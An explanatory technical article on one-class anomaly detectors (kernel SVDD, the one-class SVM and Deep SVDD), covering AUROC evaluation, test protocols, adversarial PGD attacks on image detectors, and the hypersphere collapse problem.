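# One-class and Deep SVDD detectors for out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs, and the manifold assumption they rest on

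## What a one-class detector does and how it is tested

A one-class classifier learns from examples of one kind of data, then accepts new inputs of that kind and rejects the rest. Unlike an ordinary classifier, which learns from labelled examples of every class it has to tell apart, it has no examples, or almost none, of the data it should reject, usually because nobody could collect them. Engineers who monitor a helicopter gearbox or a nuclear plant, for example, have plenty of readings from healthy operation but hardly any from a catastrophic failure. Fraud detection, medical diagnosis and network security have much the same problem.

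Many recent one-class classifiers use neural networks. *Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best known, Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description). Its network maps the training examples close to a single point, and a new input's distance from that point measures how unusual the input is.

Suppose a camera system's only job is to recognise stop signs, and its developers train it only on several hundred photographs of them. On the road it has to accept stop signs that were not in the training set, at dusk or half hidden by a branch, and reject yield signs, billboards and patches of sky. Anything that is not a stop sign is an anomaly, so no collection of anomalies represents them all. If the developers added photographs of yield signs and trained an ordinary two-class classifier, it would learn the boundary between stop signs and yield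 signs, and a billboard might fall on either side of it.

The stop signs are the *normal data*, the data the detector is meant to accept. "Normal" here means "not anomalous" and doesn't refer to the Gaussian distribution. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, note that in practice it is rather rare to have a training set confidently known to contain only normal data.

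The same review defines an anomaly as a point where the probability density of normal data, $p^+(x)$, is at or below some small level. The detector must then find the region of high density, which is feasible only if that region is small compared with the space of all possible inputs. Deep SVDD and its relatives rely on the more specific manifold assumption that normal data lie on or near a surface of far fewer dimensions than the input space. Inputs away from the surface count as anomalous.

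### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

A detector gives each input an *anomaly score*, where a higher number means more anomalous. The user picks a *threshold* and rejects every input that scores at or above it. A *false alarm* is a normal input that the detector rejects, such as a real stop sign, and a *miss* is an anomaly that it accepts. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms.

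The right threshold depends on the use. Ruff and colleagues contrast a fraud team that can investigate only a fixed number of alerts a day with a card company that blocks cards automatically and angers a customer with every false alarm. A common convention is to accept 95% of normal inputs and count how many anomalies the detector also accepts. The camera's developers could set that threshold without any anomalies, because it depends only on the scores of stop signs.

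To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs falsely rejected as the threshold varies. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly ranks above a randomly chosen normal input, as *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explained to radiologists. It is calculated by pairing every anomaly with every normal input and averaging over the pairs, where a pair counts as 1 if the anomaly has the higher score, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise.

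Suppose three stop signs score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and two anomalies, a yield sign and a billboard, score 0.6 and 0.9. Matching each stop sign with each anomaly gives six pairs.

| | Stop sign, 0.2 | Stop sign, 0.4 | Stop sign, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield sign, 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Billboard, 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The anomaly scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83.3%. No threshold separates the anomalies from the stop signs perfectly, because the yield sign scores lower than the third stop sign. A threshold of 0.5 catches both anomalies but rejects the third stop sign, while 0.8 accepts all the stop signs but misses the yield sign.

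A detector that scored inputs at random would get an AUROC of 50 on average. Values below 50 arise when anomalies tend to score *lower* than normal data. If the two anomalies had scored 0.1 and 0.3, only one pair (0.3 against 0.2) would be ranked correctly, and the AUROC would be 1/6, or 16.7. A value slightly under 50 may be noise. For example, one version of Deep SVDD averaged 49.5 in a test with bird photographs as the normal data, with a standard deviation of 1.4 over repeated runs. A value far under 50 means the ranking is reversed. Ruff and colleagues trained nine detectors on clean handwritten digits and tested them on corrupted ones. On digits with the brightness changed, the deep one-class model scored 13.7, while each of the other eight scored 99 or more.

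Reversing such a score would raise 13.7 to 86.3, but it would also lower the same model's score on digits with inverted stripes from 100 to 0. Someone would need to know which corruption to expect before deciding whether to reverse the score.

AUROC does not depend on how common anomalies are. This makes figures from different test sets easier to compare, but it can make a detector look better than it is when anomalies are rare. For example, if one input in a thousand is anomalous, a detector that catches 95% of anomalies and falsely rejects 5% of normal inputs will raise about fifty false alarms for every anomaly it catches.

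### Natural out-of-distribution inputs

The yield sign and the billboard are *natural out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs*, which are unaltered inputs from a source or class absent from the normal data. Researchers divide them into near and far. In *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for detection methods, near-OOD inputs differ from the training data only in what they depict, while far-OOD inputs also differ plainly in style. For the camera, a yield sign is near OOD and a page of handwriting is far OOD. The benchmark's standard example uses CIFAR-10 as the training data, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The near-OOD inputs are similar photographs of other things, from CIFAR-100, and the far-OOD inputs are handwritten digits and pictures of textures.

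The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) instead defines OOD inputs by their distance from the training data in feature space, where features are the quantities a model computes from the input. The two definitions often agree, but they can differ because distance depends on the features used. For example, a white cat can be closer to a white dog than to most other cats when distance is measured pixel by pixel. The textbook also counts unfamiliar members of a familiar class as OOD, such as dog breeds missing from the training set. By that standard, a Quebec stop sign, which reads "ARRÊT", is OOD for a camera trained in Germany, although the camera's owner would presumably want it to accept the sign.

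Far inputs are usually easy to detect, but not for every detector. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes a very simple statistical model of CIFAR-10's pixel values. The model separated four outside image collections from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly but did badly on a fifth, of indoor and outdoor scenes. Most of those scenes have uniform colour and texture, so their pixel values fall well within CIFAR-10's range.

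### Adversarial inputs

An *adversarial input* is one that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model err. For example, people may still see a stop sign in an altered photograph, while a road-sign classifier labels it a speed limit sign.

The *perturbation budget*, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to an input. It is meaningful only with a stated measure of that change, commonly the L∞ (L-infinity) or L2 norm. The L∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any single value in the input. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value.

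A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 values. A common budget is L∞ = 8/255, meaning that each value may move by at most 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or about 0.031 on a scale of 0 to 1. If every value moves by the full amount, the L2 length of the change is

$$\sqrt{3072}\times\frac{8}{255}\approx 55.4\times 0.0314\approx 1.74,$$

and if some values move less, it is shorter. So every change within the L∞ budget has an L2 length of at most 1.74. The reverse is false. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three values by 1 each, for an L2 length of √3 ≈ 1.73. That fits within an L2 budget of 1.74 and breaks the L∞ budget by a factor of about 32.

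The standard way to search for a damaging change within a budget is *projected gradient descent* (PGD). The attacker picks a quantity to push up, such as the classifier's error, and computes its gradient with respect to the input, which shows how each pixel value affects it. The attacker then moves all the values a small step in the direction that raises the quantity, pulls any change that exceeds the budget back inside it (the "projection"), and repeats, often for 20 steps or more. For an L∞ budget one step is

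$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t))\big),$$

where $J$ is the quantity, $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ the projection. PGD finds a strong attack, not necessarily the strongest, so a detector that survives it may still fall to a better search.

Attacks differ in what the attacker chooses for $J$. In a *detector-blind attack*, $J$ is the error of some other model. For example, an attacker might alter a stop sign to fool a road-sign classifier, ignoring the one-class detector that screens the classifier's inputs. The detector may well flag the altered sign. Ruff and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on German stop signs. In a *detector-aware attack*, $J$ is built from the detector's own anomaly score. The attacker can lower a billboard's score until the detector accepts it as a stop sign, or raise a real stop sign's score until the detector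 rejects it.

An attack can push a detector's AUROC below 50, the level of chance, and modest shifts in the scores of the six pairs above are enough to do it. If an attacker raises each stop sign's score by 0.2, to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and lowers each anomaly's by 0.2, to 0.4 and 0.7, the yield sign ties with one stop sign and loses to two, and the billboard beats two and loses to one. That gives 2½ out of 6, so the AUROC falls from 83.3 to 41.7. Real attacks can lower it further. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025), PGD aimed at a detector of manufacturing defects cut its AUROC from above 75 to between 21 and 34. That detector compares images with their nearest normal neighbours and is not a Deep SVDD, but AUROC is calculated the same way for any score.

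### The one-versus-rest protocol

Real anomalies are scarce, so researchers mostly test detectors on labelled datasets built for classification. In the *one-versus-rest protocol*, one class is treated as normal and all the others as anomalies. On CIFAR-10, Ruff and colleagues trained a detector on the 5,000 training images of one class, say ships, then scored all 10,000 test images, of which 1,000 show ships, and computed the AUROC. They did this for each of the ten classes, with ten random starts each. The protocol is still in use. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) sets up the same ten problems, again with ten random starts per class.

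Experiments don't always follow the rule that the detector gets only normal examples. The 2026 experiments use no anomalies in training but keep all the classes in the validation data, the images set aside for checking a model before the final test. Ruff and colleagues tuned one of the older methods in their comparison on a tenth of the test images, which they acknowledged gave it a small supervised advantage. The developers of the stop-sign camera would have no anomalies to use for validation or tuning.

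A larger worry is that the protocol omits conditions a detector would meet in practice. The anomalies come from the same dataset as the normal data, so they share its style and differ in content, which makes them near OOD in *OpenOOD*'s sense. The test may never include simple defects such as added noise. Nine in ten test images are anomalies, whereas in deployment they might be one in a thousand. Salehi and colleagues object mainly that a single class is too uniform to represent normal data, which in practice are varied.

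One remedy is to reverse the protocol, so that all classes but one are normal and the remaining class is the anomaly. The choice of protocol can change which method performs best. *NeuCoReClass AD* (2025) compared both protocols on time series such as sensor readings. Deep SVDD was the strongest method under one-versus-rest, where only one class is normal, but it scored 6.22 AUROC points below the study's own method when many classes were normal.

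The reversed test also has a defect, which Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) measured with three simple detectors in *Testing the Test*. They held out each class of a dataset in turn and counted how often the AUROC fell below 50. Averaged over the detectors, this happened in 3% of cases on the raw pixels of Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and in 43% on CIFAR-10. The held-out class often lies closer to the bulk of the nine normal classes than many normal images do, so a score that measures distance from normal data ranks it as more normal than those images. They also propose a check that needs no training, which is to find each image's nearest neighbours and count how many belong to a different class. The share was 24% on Fashion-MNIST and 76% on CIFAR-10. Where it is high, a poor AUROC may reflect the overlap between classes as much as any weakness of the detector. A good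 AUROC is then weak evidence that the detector would catch other kinds of anomaly.

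## Kernel methods: the one-class SVM and the smallest enclosing sphere

Deep SVDD takes its name from support vector data description (SVDD), an older method that fits the smallest sphere around most of the normal data. *Data Domain Description using Support Vectors* (Tax and Duin, 1999) introduced it as "support vector domain description". *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection* (Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues, 1999) introduced the one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a flat boundary instead of a sphere. With the most widely used settings, the two methods give the same detector.

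### Estimating a region instead of a density

Both methods look for a region that holds most of the normal data and little else. The *support* of a distribution is the set of points where its density is above zero, but this can be too large to be useful. The support of a Gaussian distribution, for example, is the whole number line. A more practical target is the smallest region that holds a chosen share, $1-\alpha$, of the normal data. It consists of the points where the density exceeds some level $\tau_\alpha$,

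$$C_\alpha=\{x : p^+(x)>\tau_\alpha\},$$

so statisticians call the task *level-set estimation*. For a standard Gaussian and α = 0.05, the region is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96. The half-line below 1.645 also holds 95% of the distribution, but it is infinitely long.

A detector that accepts only $C_\alpha$ has a false-alarm rate of α, but its miss rate depends on where the anomalies fall. If anomalies were equally likely to appear anywhere in the input space, the chance of missing one would be the region's share of the total volume, so the smallest region would miss the fewest. Ruff and colleagues point out in their review that the one-class SVM implicitly makes this assumption. The assumption is crude for the stop-sign camera, which will capture many yield signs and hardly any images of random pixels.

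Schölkopf et al. (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, learn a function that is positive inside the region and negative outside it, and need not be accurate as a density. Estimating the whole density and then thresholding it would amount to finding the regions for every α when the user needs only one, and it generally takes more training examples. The method follows a principle, cited in the review, from Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of the theory behind SVMs, that someone with limited data should not solve a more general problem on the way to a specific one.

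### The two optimisation problems

Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the training examples, and let φ be a function that maps each input to a point in some feature space. SVDD solves

$$\min_{c,\,R,\,\xi}\;\left(R^2+\frac{\xi_1+\dots+\xi_n}{\nu n}\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \xi_i\ge 0 \;\text{ and }\; \|\varphi(x_i)-c\|^2-\xi_i\le R^2 \;\text{ for every } i.$$

Here $c$ is the centre of the sphere and $R$ its radius. The *slack variable* $\xi_i$ allows example $i$ to lie outside the sphere, but with a penalty. Without slack, one mislabelled photograph could make the sphere much larger. The number ν (nu), above 0 and at most 1, sets the weight of the penalty, and a larger ν reduces it. After training, the anomaly score of a new input $x$ is its squared distance from the centre, $\|\varphi(x)-c\|^2$, and the detector rejects $x$ if the score exceeds $R^2$.

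The slack of an example outside the sphere is its squared distance from the centre minus the squared radius. An example 5 units from the centre of a sphere of radius 3 has a slack of 25 − 9 = 16, although it is only 2 units from the surface. *One Class Classification for Anomaly Detection* (2011) argues that slack variables lack a clear geometric meaning. Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, write the penalty weight $1/(\nu n)$ as a single constant, $C$, and also show how any known anomalies can be used to tighten the sphere.

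The one-class SVM solves

$$\min_{w,\,\rho,\,\xi}\;\left(\tfrac12\|w\|^2-\rho+\frac{\xi_1+\dots+\xi_n}{\nu n}\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \xi_i\ge 0 \;\text{ and }\; \langle w,\varphi(x_i)\rangle+\xi_i\ge\rho \;\text{ for every } i.$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which for ordinary vectors is the sum of the products of matching entries. The boundary is a *hyperplane*, which generalises a plane to any number of dimensions. The hyperplane is perpendicular to the vector $w$ and lies at a distance of $\rho/\|w\|$ from the origin. The first two terms push the hyperplane away from the origin, while the slack term penalises examples left on the origin's side. The detector accepts $x$ if $\langle w,\varphi(x)\rangle\ge\rho$.

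Both problems are convex, though the sphere problem becomes so only when $R^2$ replaces $R$ as the variable. A solver therefore cannot get stuck at a poor local solution, as it can when training a neural network. Chang, Lee and Lin also prove, in *A Revisit to Support Vector Data Description*, that the sphere's best centre is unique.

### What the kernel does

A sphere around the raw inputs suits only data that form a round cloud. If the normal data form a ring or two separate clusters, any sphere that holds them also holds a lot of empty space. The mapping φ is meant to rearrange the data so that a sphere or a hyperplane fits them better.

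Neither method has to compute φ itself, because both need only inner products between mapped points. A *kernel* is a function that gives these directly, $k(x,x')=\langle\varphi(x),\varphi(x')\rangle$. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which equals 1 when the two inputs are identical and approaches 0 when they are far apart compared with the *kernel width*, σ. Its feature space has infinitely many dimensions, so writing out φ(x) would be impossible anyway.

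The best centre turns out to be a weighted average of the mapped training examples, $c=\sum_i\alpha_i\varphi(x_i)$, where the weights $\alpha_i$ are never negative and add up to 1. (They have nothing to do with the false-alarm rate α.) Expanding the squared distance gives

$$\|\varphi(x)-c\|^2=k(x,x)-2\sum_i\alpha_i\,k(x_i,x)+\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,k(x_i,x_j).$$

With the Gaussian kernel, the first term is always 1 and the last is the same for every $x$, so only the middle term varies. It is a sum of bumps, one centered on each training example with a positive weight, and the score is low where this sum is high. The sphere's surface corresponds to a contour line of the sum, so the boundary in the input space can bend around the data or split into separate regions.

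Suppose the training data are just two numbers, 0 and 4, with no slack allowed. By symmetry, each gets a weight of ½. If σ = 4, the bumps merge into one hill that peaks at 2, and the detector accepts everything from 0 to 4. If σ = 1, the sum of the bumps is 0.50 at each training point but only 0.14 halfway between them, so the detector rejects everything between 0 and 4 except slivers less than 0.003 wide beside the two training points. The better choice of σ depends on whether a reading of 2 is normal, which can't be determined from two examples.

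### Why the two methods agree

With the Gaussian kernel, $k(x,x)=1$ for every input, so every mapped point is at distance 1 from the origin. All the data lie on the surface of one large sphere. SVDD's smaller sphere cuts a cap out of that surface, and a hyperplane can cut out the same cap. In symbols,

$$\|\varphi(x)-c\|^2\le R^2 \iff \langle c,\varphi(x)\rangle\ge \tfrac12\left(1+\|c\|^2-R^2\right),$$

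which is the one-class SVM's rule with $w=c$ and the right-hand side as ρ.

The two methods also choose the *same* cap. Rewritten in terms of the weights, SVDD maximises

$$\sum_i\alpha_i\,k(x_i,x_i)-\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,k(x_i,x_j),$$

with each weight between 0 and $1/(\nu n)$ and a total of 1. When $k(x_i,x_i)=1$, the first sum is always 1, and what remains is to minimise the second. The one-class SVM's problem reduces to the same minimisation. This works for any kernel for which $k(x,x)$ is constant.

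The formula also explains why the one-class SVM separates the data from the origin. An input far from every training example has kernel values near 0 with all of them, so its inner product with $w$ is also near 0, which puts it on the origin's side of the hyperplane.

The two methods can differ with other kernels. For example, the linear kernel is the inner product of the inputs, so SVDD draws an ordinary sphere around the data and the one-class SVM draws an ordinary plane beside them. Chou, Lin and Lin, in *Dual Coordinate-Descent Methods for Linear One-Class SVM and SVDD*, suggest that these linear versions may suit some high-dimensional data better than the kernel versions.

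### The ν-property

The *ν-property* is that ν is an upper limit on the share of training examples outside the boundary and a lower limit on the share outside or exactly on it.

This is easiest to see with the centre fixed, as in Ruff and colleagues' proof for Deep SVDD, so that only the radius is left to choose. With ten training examples and ν = 0.25, νn = 2.5 and each unit of slack adds 1/2.5 = 0.4 to the objective. Suppose the four examples farthest from the centre are at distances 5, 4, 3 and 2, and the other six are closer.

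| Radius | Examples outside | R² | Cost of slack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 16 | 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 | 19.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 0.4 × (16 + 7) = 9.2 | 18.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.4 × (21 + 12 + 5) = 15.2 | 19.2 |

The best radius is 3, the third-largest distance, which leaves two examples outside. Reducing $R^2$ by one unit lowers the objective by 1 but adds a penalty of 0.4 for each example outside. With two examples outside, the added penalty is 0.8, so shrinking the sphere lowers the objective. Once the sphere shrinks past the third example, the added penalty is 1.2, so shrinking it further raises the objective. At the best radius, 20% of the ten examples are outside, which is at most 25%, and 30% are outside or on the boundary, which is at least 25%. The distances do not affect these counts, as long as no two of the largest are equal.

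If νn is a whole number, the best radius may not be unique. With ν = 0.2, each unit of slack adds 0.5 to the total. When two examples are outside the sphere, increasing $R^2$ reduces the slack penalty by the same amount, so every radius from 3 to 4 gives the same total, 20.5. Chang and colleagues show that such ties can also occur when the centre is free, and that any radius in the interval is optimal. They recommend using the midpoint of the interval for $R^2$, which is 12.5 here, or a radius of about 3.54.

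When the centre is free, the ν-property follows from the weights. An example inside the sphere has weight 0, an example outside has the maximum weight, $1/(\nu n)$, and an example on the boundary can have any weight in between. For ten examples and ν = 0.25, the maximum is 0.4. Three examples outside would have a total weight of 1.2, but the weights add up to 1, so at most two can be outside. Two examples can have a total weight of at most 0.8, so at least three must have positive weight. The examples with positive weight are called *support vectors*, and the methods are named after them.

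The methods become simpler at the extremes of ν. If ν is below $1/n$, slack is penalised so heavily that the sphere encloses every training example. If ν = 1, every weight must be $1/n$, and the centre is the plain average of the mapped examples. With a Gaussian kernel, the detector then ranks inputs exactly as a *kernel density estimate* does, which averages identical Gaussians centred on the training examples.

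A user who suspects that 5% of the training photographs are not stop signs can set ν to 0.05, which lets the method leave up to 5% of the photographs outside the boundary. But the ν-property applies only to the training examples. In the example with the numbers 0 and 4, the narrow kernel left no training example outside, yet the detector would reject nearly every new reading between those two numbers. The false-alarm rate on new normal data can be far above ν if the kernel is too narrow for the amount of data.

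### Cost, kernel width and high-dimensional inputs

The standard solvers work with the kernel values of all pairs of training examples. There are 25 million values for 5,000 examples and a trillion for a million examples, which would take up 8 terabytes at 8 bytes each. Ruff and colleagues say that the computation time of kernel methods grows at least with the square of the number of examples, unless one uses approximations. In *Scaling up Support Vector Data Description by Using Core-Sets*, Chu, Tsang and Kwok say that the running time of SVDD's standard formulation grows with the cube of the number of examples, so doubling the data makes it eight times as long. They approximate the solution using core-sets, which are small subsets whose enclosing sphere nearly encloses all the data.

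The detector also has to store its support vectors and compare every new input with each of them. By the ν-property, at least νn of the n training examples are support vectors, so a detector trained on a million examples with ν = 0.1 needs at least 100,000 comparisons per input.

The kernel width is harder to choose, because the best value depends on the data and the user has no anomalies to test it on. Ruff and colleagues chose from ten widths by tuning on test images. Theory gives only general guidance. *Consistency and Convergence Rates of One-Class SVMs and Related Algorithms* (Vert and Vert, 2006) gave the first proof that the one-class SVM's region approaches the true level set as the amount of data grows, if the kernel width shrinks towards zero at a suitable rate.

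That convergence can be very slow when inputs have many dimensions. For the smoothest densities that Vert and Vert consider, their upper bound on the squared error shrinks roughly as $n^{-2/(3d+4)}$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. Halving the bound takes 32 times as much data in two dimensions and about 131,000 times as much in ten, though the actual error may fall faster. The theorem also assumes that the data have a density over the whole input space, so it does not cover data that lie exactly on a lower-dimensional surface.

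Because SVDD relies on distances between raw inputs, it is also sensitive to the scale of individual features, as Juszczak, Tax and Duin found in *Feature scaling in support vector data description*. If a gearbox sensor reports vibration in micrometres instead of millimetres, its readings become 1,000 times larger and can outweigh the temperature readings in every distance.

Even well-scaled features can hide an anomaly if there are enough of them. Suppose an input has 3,072 independent values, as many as a CIFAR-10 image, and in normal data each follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squared distance of a normal input from the mean is then about 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 78. An anomaly that shifts one value by 5 standard deviations is obvious in that value alone, but it adds only 25 to the squared distance on average, less than a third of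 that distance's standard deviation. Real pixels are not independent, so the effect is weaker in photographs, but many of the differences between two photographs of stop signs still come from lighting and background.

Users of kernel methods therefore usually reduce the inputs to fewer, more relevant features first. Ruff and colleagues used principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and retained at least 95% of the variance. This shortens the input, but a direction with high variance may reflect the weather rather than the sign. For images, *One-Class Classification* (Perera, Oza and Patel, 2021) found that most methods since 2017 use features from deep neural networks. Some apply a classical one-class classifier to those features, while others, including Deep SVDD, train the features and the classifier together.

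## Deep SVDD: learning the features and the sphere together

Kernel SVDD takes the feature map φ as given and optimises the centre and radius. Deep SVDD instead fixes the centre and trains a neural network as the feature map until it maps normal examples close to that centre. If this works, the network learns to ignore lighting and background, and nobody has to design features for stop signs by hand.

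### The training procedure

Ruff and colleagues first train an *autoencoder* on the normal data. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses each input to a shorter list of numbers, and a decoder, which approximately reconstructs the input from that list. Training reduces the squared difference between the input and its reconstruction. They then discard the decoder and use the encoder as the starting point for φ. For CIFAR-10, the encoder has three convolutional layers and a final layer with 128 outputs, so it maps the 3,072 values of an image to a point in a 128-dimensional space.

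They then pass training examples through the encoder once, set the centre $c$ to the mean of the outputs, and keep it fixed for the rest of training. Other positions gave similar results, but training converged faster and more reliably when $c$ was near the initial outputs.

Finally, they train the weights to bring the outputs closer to $c$. The simpler of their two objectives, *one-class Deep SVDD*, is

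$$\min_{W}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\varphi(x_i;W)-c\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\|W^\ell\|_F^2,$$

where $W^1,\dots,W^L$ are the weight matrices of the network's layers. The first term is the mean squared distance from the centre. The second, *weight decay*, is the sum of all the squared weights multiplied by λ/2. It discourages large weights, but only faintly in their experiments, where λ was one millionth.

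*Soft-boundary Deep SVDD* also has a radius:

$$\min_{R,\,W}\;R^2+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^n\max\{0,\;\|\varphi(x_i;W)-c\|^2-R^2\}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\|W^\ell\|_F^2.$$

The first two terms match kernel SVDD, with each example's slack written out as a maximum, and ν still limits the share of training examples outside the sphere. Only examples outside the sphere contribute to the gradient for the weights, whereas in the one-class version every example does. Setting ν = 1 turns the soft-boundary version into the one-class version. The penalty on slack is then low enough that the sphere can shrink until every example is outside it. Then $R^2$ cancels and only the mean squared distance remains.

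The radius and the weights are on different scales, so a single step size may suit them badly. Ruff and colleagues therefore alternate between training the weights for five epochs (passes through the training data) with the radius fixed and searching for the best radius with the weights fixed. In *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), Chong, Ruff and colleagues take the radius directly from the sorted distances. With ν = 0.1, the radius is the distance within which 90% of the training examples fall.

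As in kernel SVDD, the anomaly score is the squared distance from the centre,

$$s(x)=\|\varphi(x;W^*)-c\|^2,$$

where $W^*$ stands for the trained weights. In the soft-boundary version, the user can subtract $R^2$, which makes the score positive outside the sphere and negative inside it.

The detector stores only the network's weights, the centre and the radius. The CIFAR-10 network has roughly 520,000 weights whether it trains on 5,000 images or 5 million, while a kernel method would have to store more support vectors as the data grow. But the optimization problem is no longer convex, so training from different random initial weights can produce different detectors.

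### Hypersphere collapse

Neither objective contains a term for anomalies. The loss falls when normal examples move towards $c$, and anomalies end up elsewhere only if the network keeps a feature that distinguishes them. A network that maps every input to $c$ has zero distance loss but cannot detect anomalies. Ruff and colleagues call this *hypersphere collapse*, because the radius shrinks to zero, and they prove three propositions about what makes it possible.

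A network whose weights are all zero gives the same output, $c_0$, for every input. If $c=c_0$, every distance is zero, and so are the best radius and the weight decay. No term in either objective can be negative, so this useless network is an optimal solution. With the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with 0, and no bias terms, $c_0$ is the origin, so the centre must be somewhere else. The centre must also stay fixed, because an optimiser that could move it could bring it to $c_0$. Even a small move towards $c_0$ lowers the loss if the final layer's weights shrink in proportion. For example, multiplying both $c$ and those weights by 0.1 makes every squared distance 100 times smaller without changing how the detector ranks any two inputs.

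The second proposition is about *bias terms*, the constants that a layer adds to its output whatever the input. If the last layer has them, training can set that layer's weights to zero and its bias to $c$, so that the network maps every input to the centre. A bias in an earlier layer can have the same effect if the later layers can turn the resulting constant into $c$. Moving the centre does not prevent this, because training can adjust the bias to match.

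The third proposition shows that a network can create a bias from a *bounded activation function*. The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, never exceeds 1. If one feature is at least 0.1 for every training input and the network multiplies it by a weight of 100, the sigmoid receives at least 10 and always returns a number between 0.99995 and 1. The next layer can use this near-constant as a bias. ReLU is bounded only from below, by 0, and a constant 0 can't serve as a bias.

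Ruff and colleagues therefore fix the centre away from $c_0$, remove all bias terms and use unbounded activations. In a plain ReLU network, these restrictions rule out total collapse. Without biases, doubling every input value doubles the output, so if some input maps to $c$, its double maps to $2c$, which is a different point unless $c$ is the origin.

### What the restrictions leave open

A detector can fail without a total collapse. Suppose each input has two numbers, $u$ and $v$. In the normal data, $u$ is always 1, while $v$ varies between −1 and 1 and averages 0. The network is a single linear layer without a bias, $\varphi(u,v)=ua+vb$, with weight vectors $a$ and $b$. The first forward pass puts the centre at the mean output, which is $a$. The distance loss is then $\|b\|^2$ times the average of $v^2$. Training removes this loss by shrinking $b$ to zero, so the detector ignores $v$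 even when its value is abnormal.

The trained network computes $\varphi(u,v)=ua$ and maps every normal example exactly to the centre. It can do this within the restrictions because $u$ is constant in the normal data and so acts as the missing bias. An input with $u=3$ gets a high score, but one with $u=1$ and $v=50$ gets a score of zero, although it is far from every normal example.

Discarding $v$ is right if $v$ is the brightness of the background, which the stop-sign camera should ignore, but it hides any anomaly that differs from normal inputs only in $v$. The loss is the same in both cases. Principal component analysis would keep $v$, since all the variance lies in that direction.

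Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues (2025), in *On Uniformly Scaling Flows*, prove that the loss can be close to zero while the ranking is completely reversed. Their normal data follow a standard Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions, with $d>2$. They construct a function that sends an input at distance $r$ from the mean to a point at distance $1/(\alpha r)$ from the centre, so the most unusual inputs land closest to it. The mean squared distance is

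$$\frac{1}{\alpha^2(d-2)},$$

which approaches zero as α grows. With $d=10$ and α = 10 it is 0.00125. A typical normal input has $r\approx3.2$, and an anomaly at $r=30$ gets a score about 90 times *lower*. The proof leaves out weight decay and shows that such solutions exist, not that training finds them. In their tests on mixtures of two Gaussians, though, the distances that Deep SVDD learned did not consistently track the true density.

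Near-total collapse also happens in practice. Chong and colleagues trained standard Deep SVDD, with the restrictions in place, starting from a ResNet-18 network pretrained on other images. At high learning rates, its features still shrank to a single point. At a low learning rate, restoring the bias terms made almost no difference: the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 67.7 with them and 67.9 without. They kept the epoch that scored best on validation data that included anomalies, so the choice of when to stop may have protected these models more than the restrictions did.

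Autoencoder pretraining offers only partial protection. The encoder's features initially contain enough information to reconstruct the inputs, but once the decoder is removed, no term in the objective preserves that information.

### Regularisers and pretrained features

Removing bias terms can also make the features worse, so Chong and colleagues restored the biases and tried to prevent collapse by adding a penalty to the loss.

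Their first penalty uses random noise. They add a linear classifier on top of the features and, at every step, give each training image a new set of random yes-or-no labels for the classifier to predict. A classifier can separate images only if their features differ, so they reason that the random labels should keep the features spread out. But random labels can't be predicted, so the lowest average loss is log 2 per label, which the classifier reaches by giving every label a probability of ½. It can do that even when all the features are identical. The noise may disturb training enough to prevent collapse, but the penalty does not make the collapsed solution any worse. In their experiments, the penalty did settle at log 2, and the models still collapsed at high learning rates.

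The second penalty applies when the variance of the features within a batch falls below a threshold. A collapsed network has no variance, so it does incur this penalty. The threshold is hard to choose. A fixed threshold prevented collapse at high learning rates but could severely hinder feature learning. Chong and colleagues instead started at 0.1 and divided the threshold by ten every three epochs, so it was 0.0001 after nine epochs. These models collapsed at high learning rates too.

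The results varied with the data. In one test, the anomalies were images with random strokes painted over them. The variance penalty raised the AUROC of one-class Deep SVDD from 73.6 to 78.7 on photographs but lowered it from 81.8 to 75.7 on paintings. The noise penalty raised it to 76.6 on the photographs and did not change it on the paintings.

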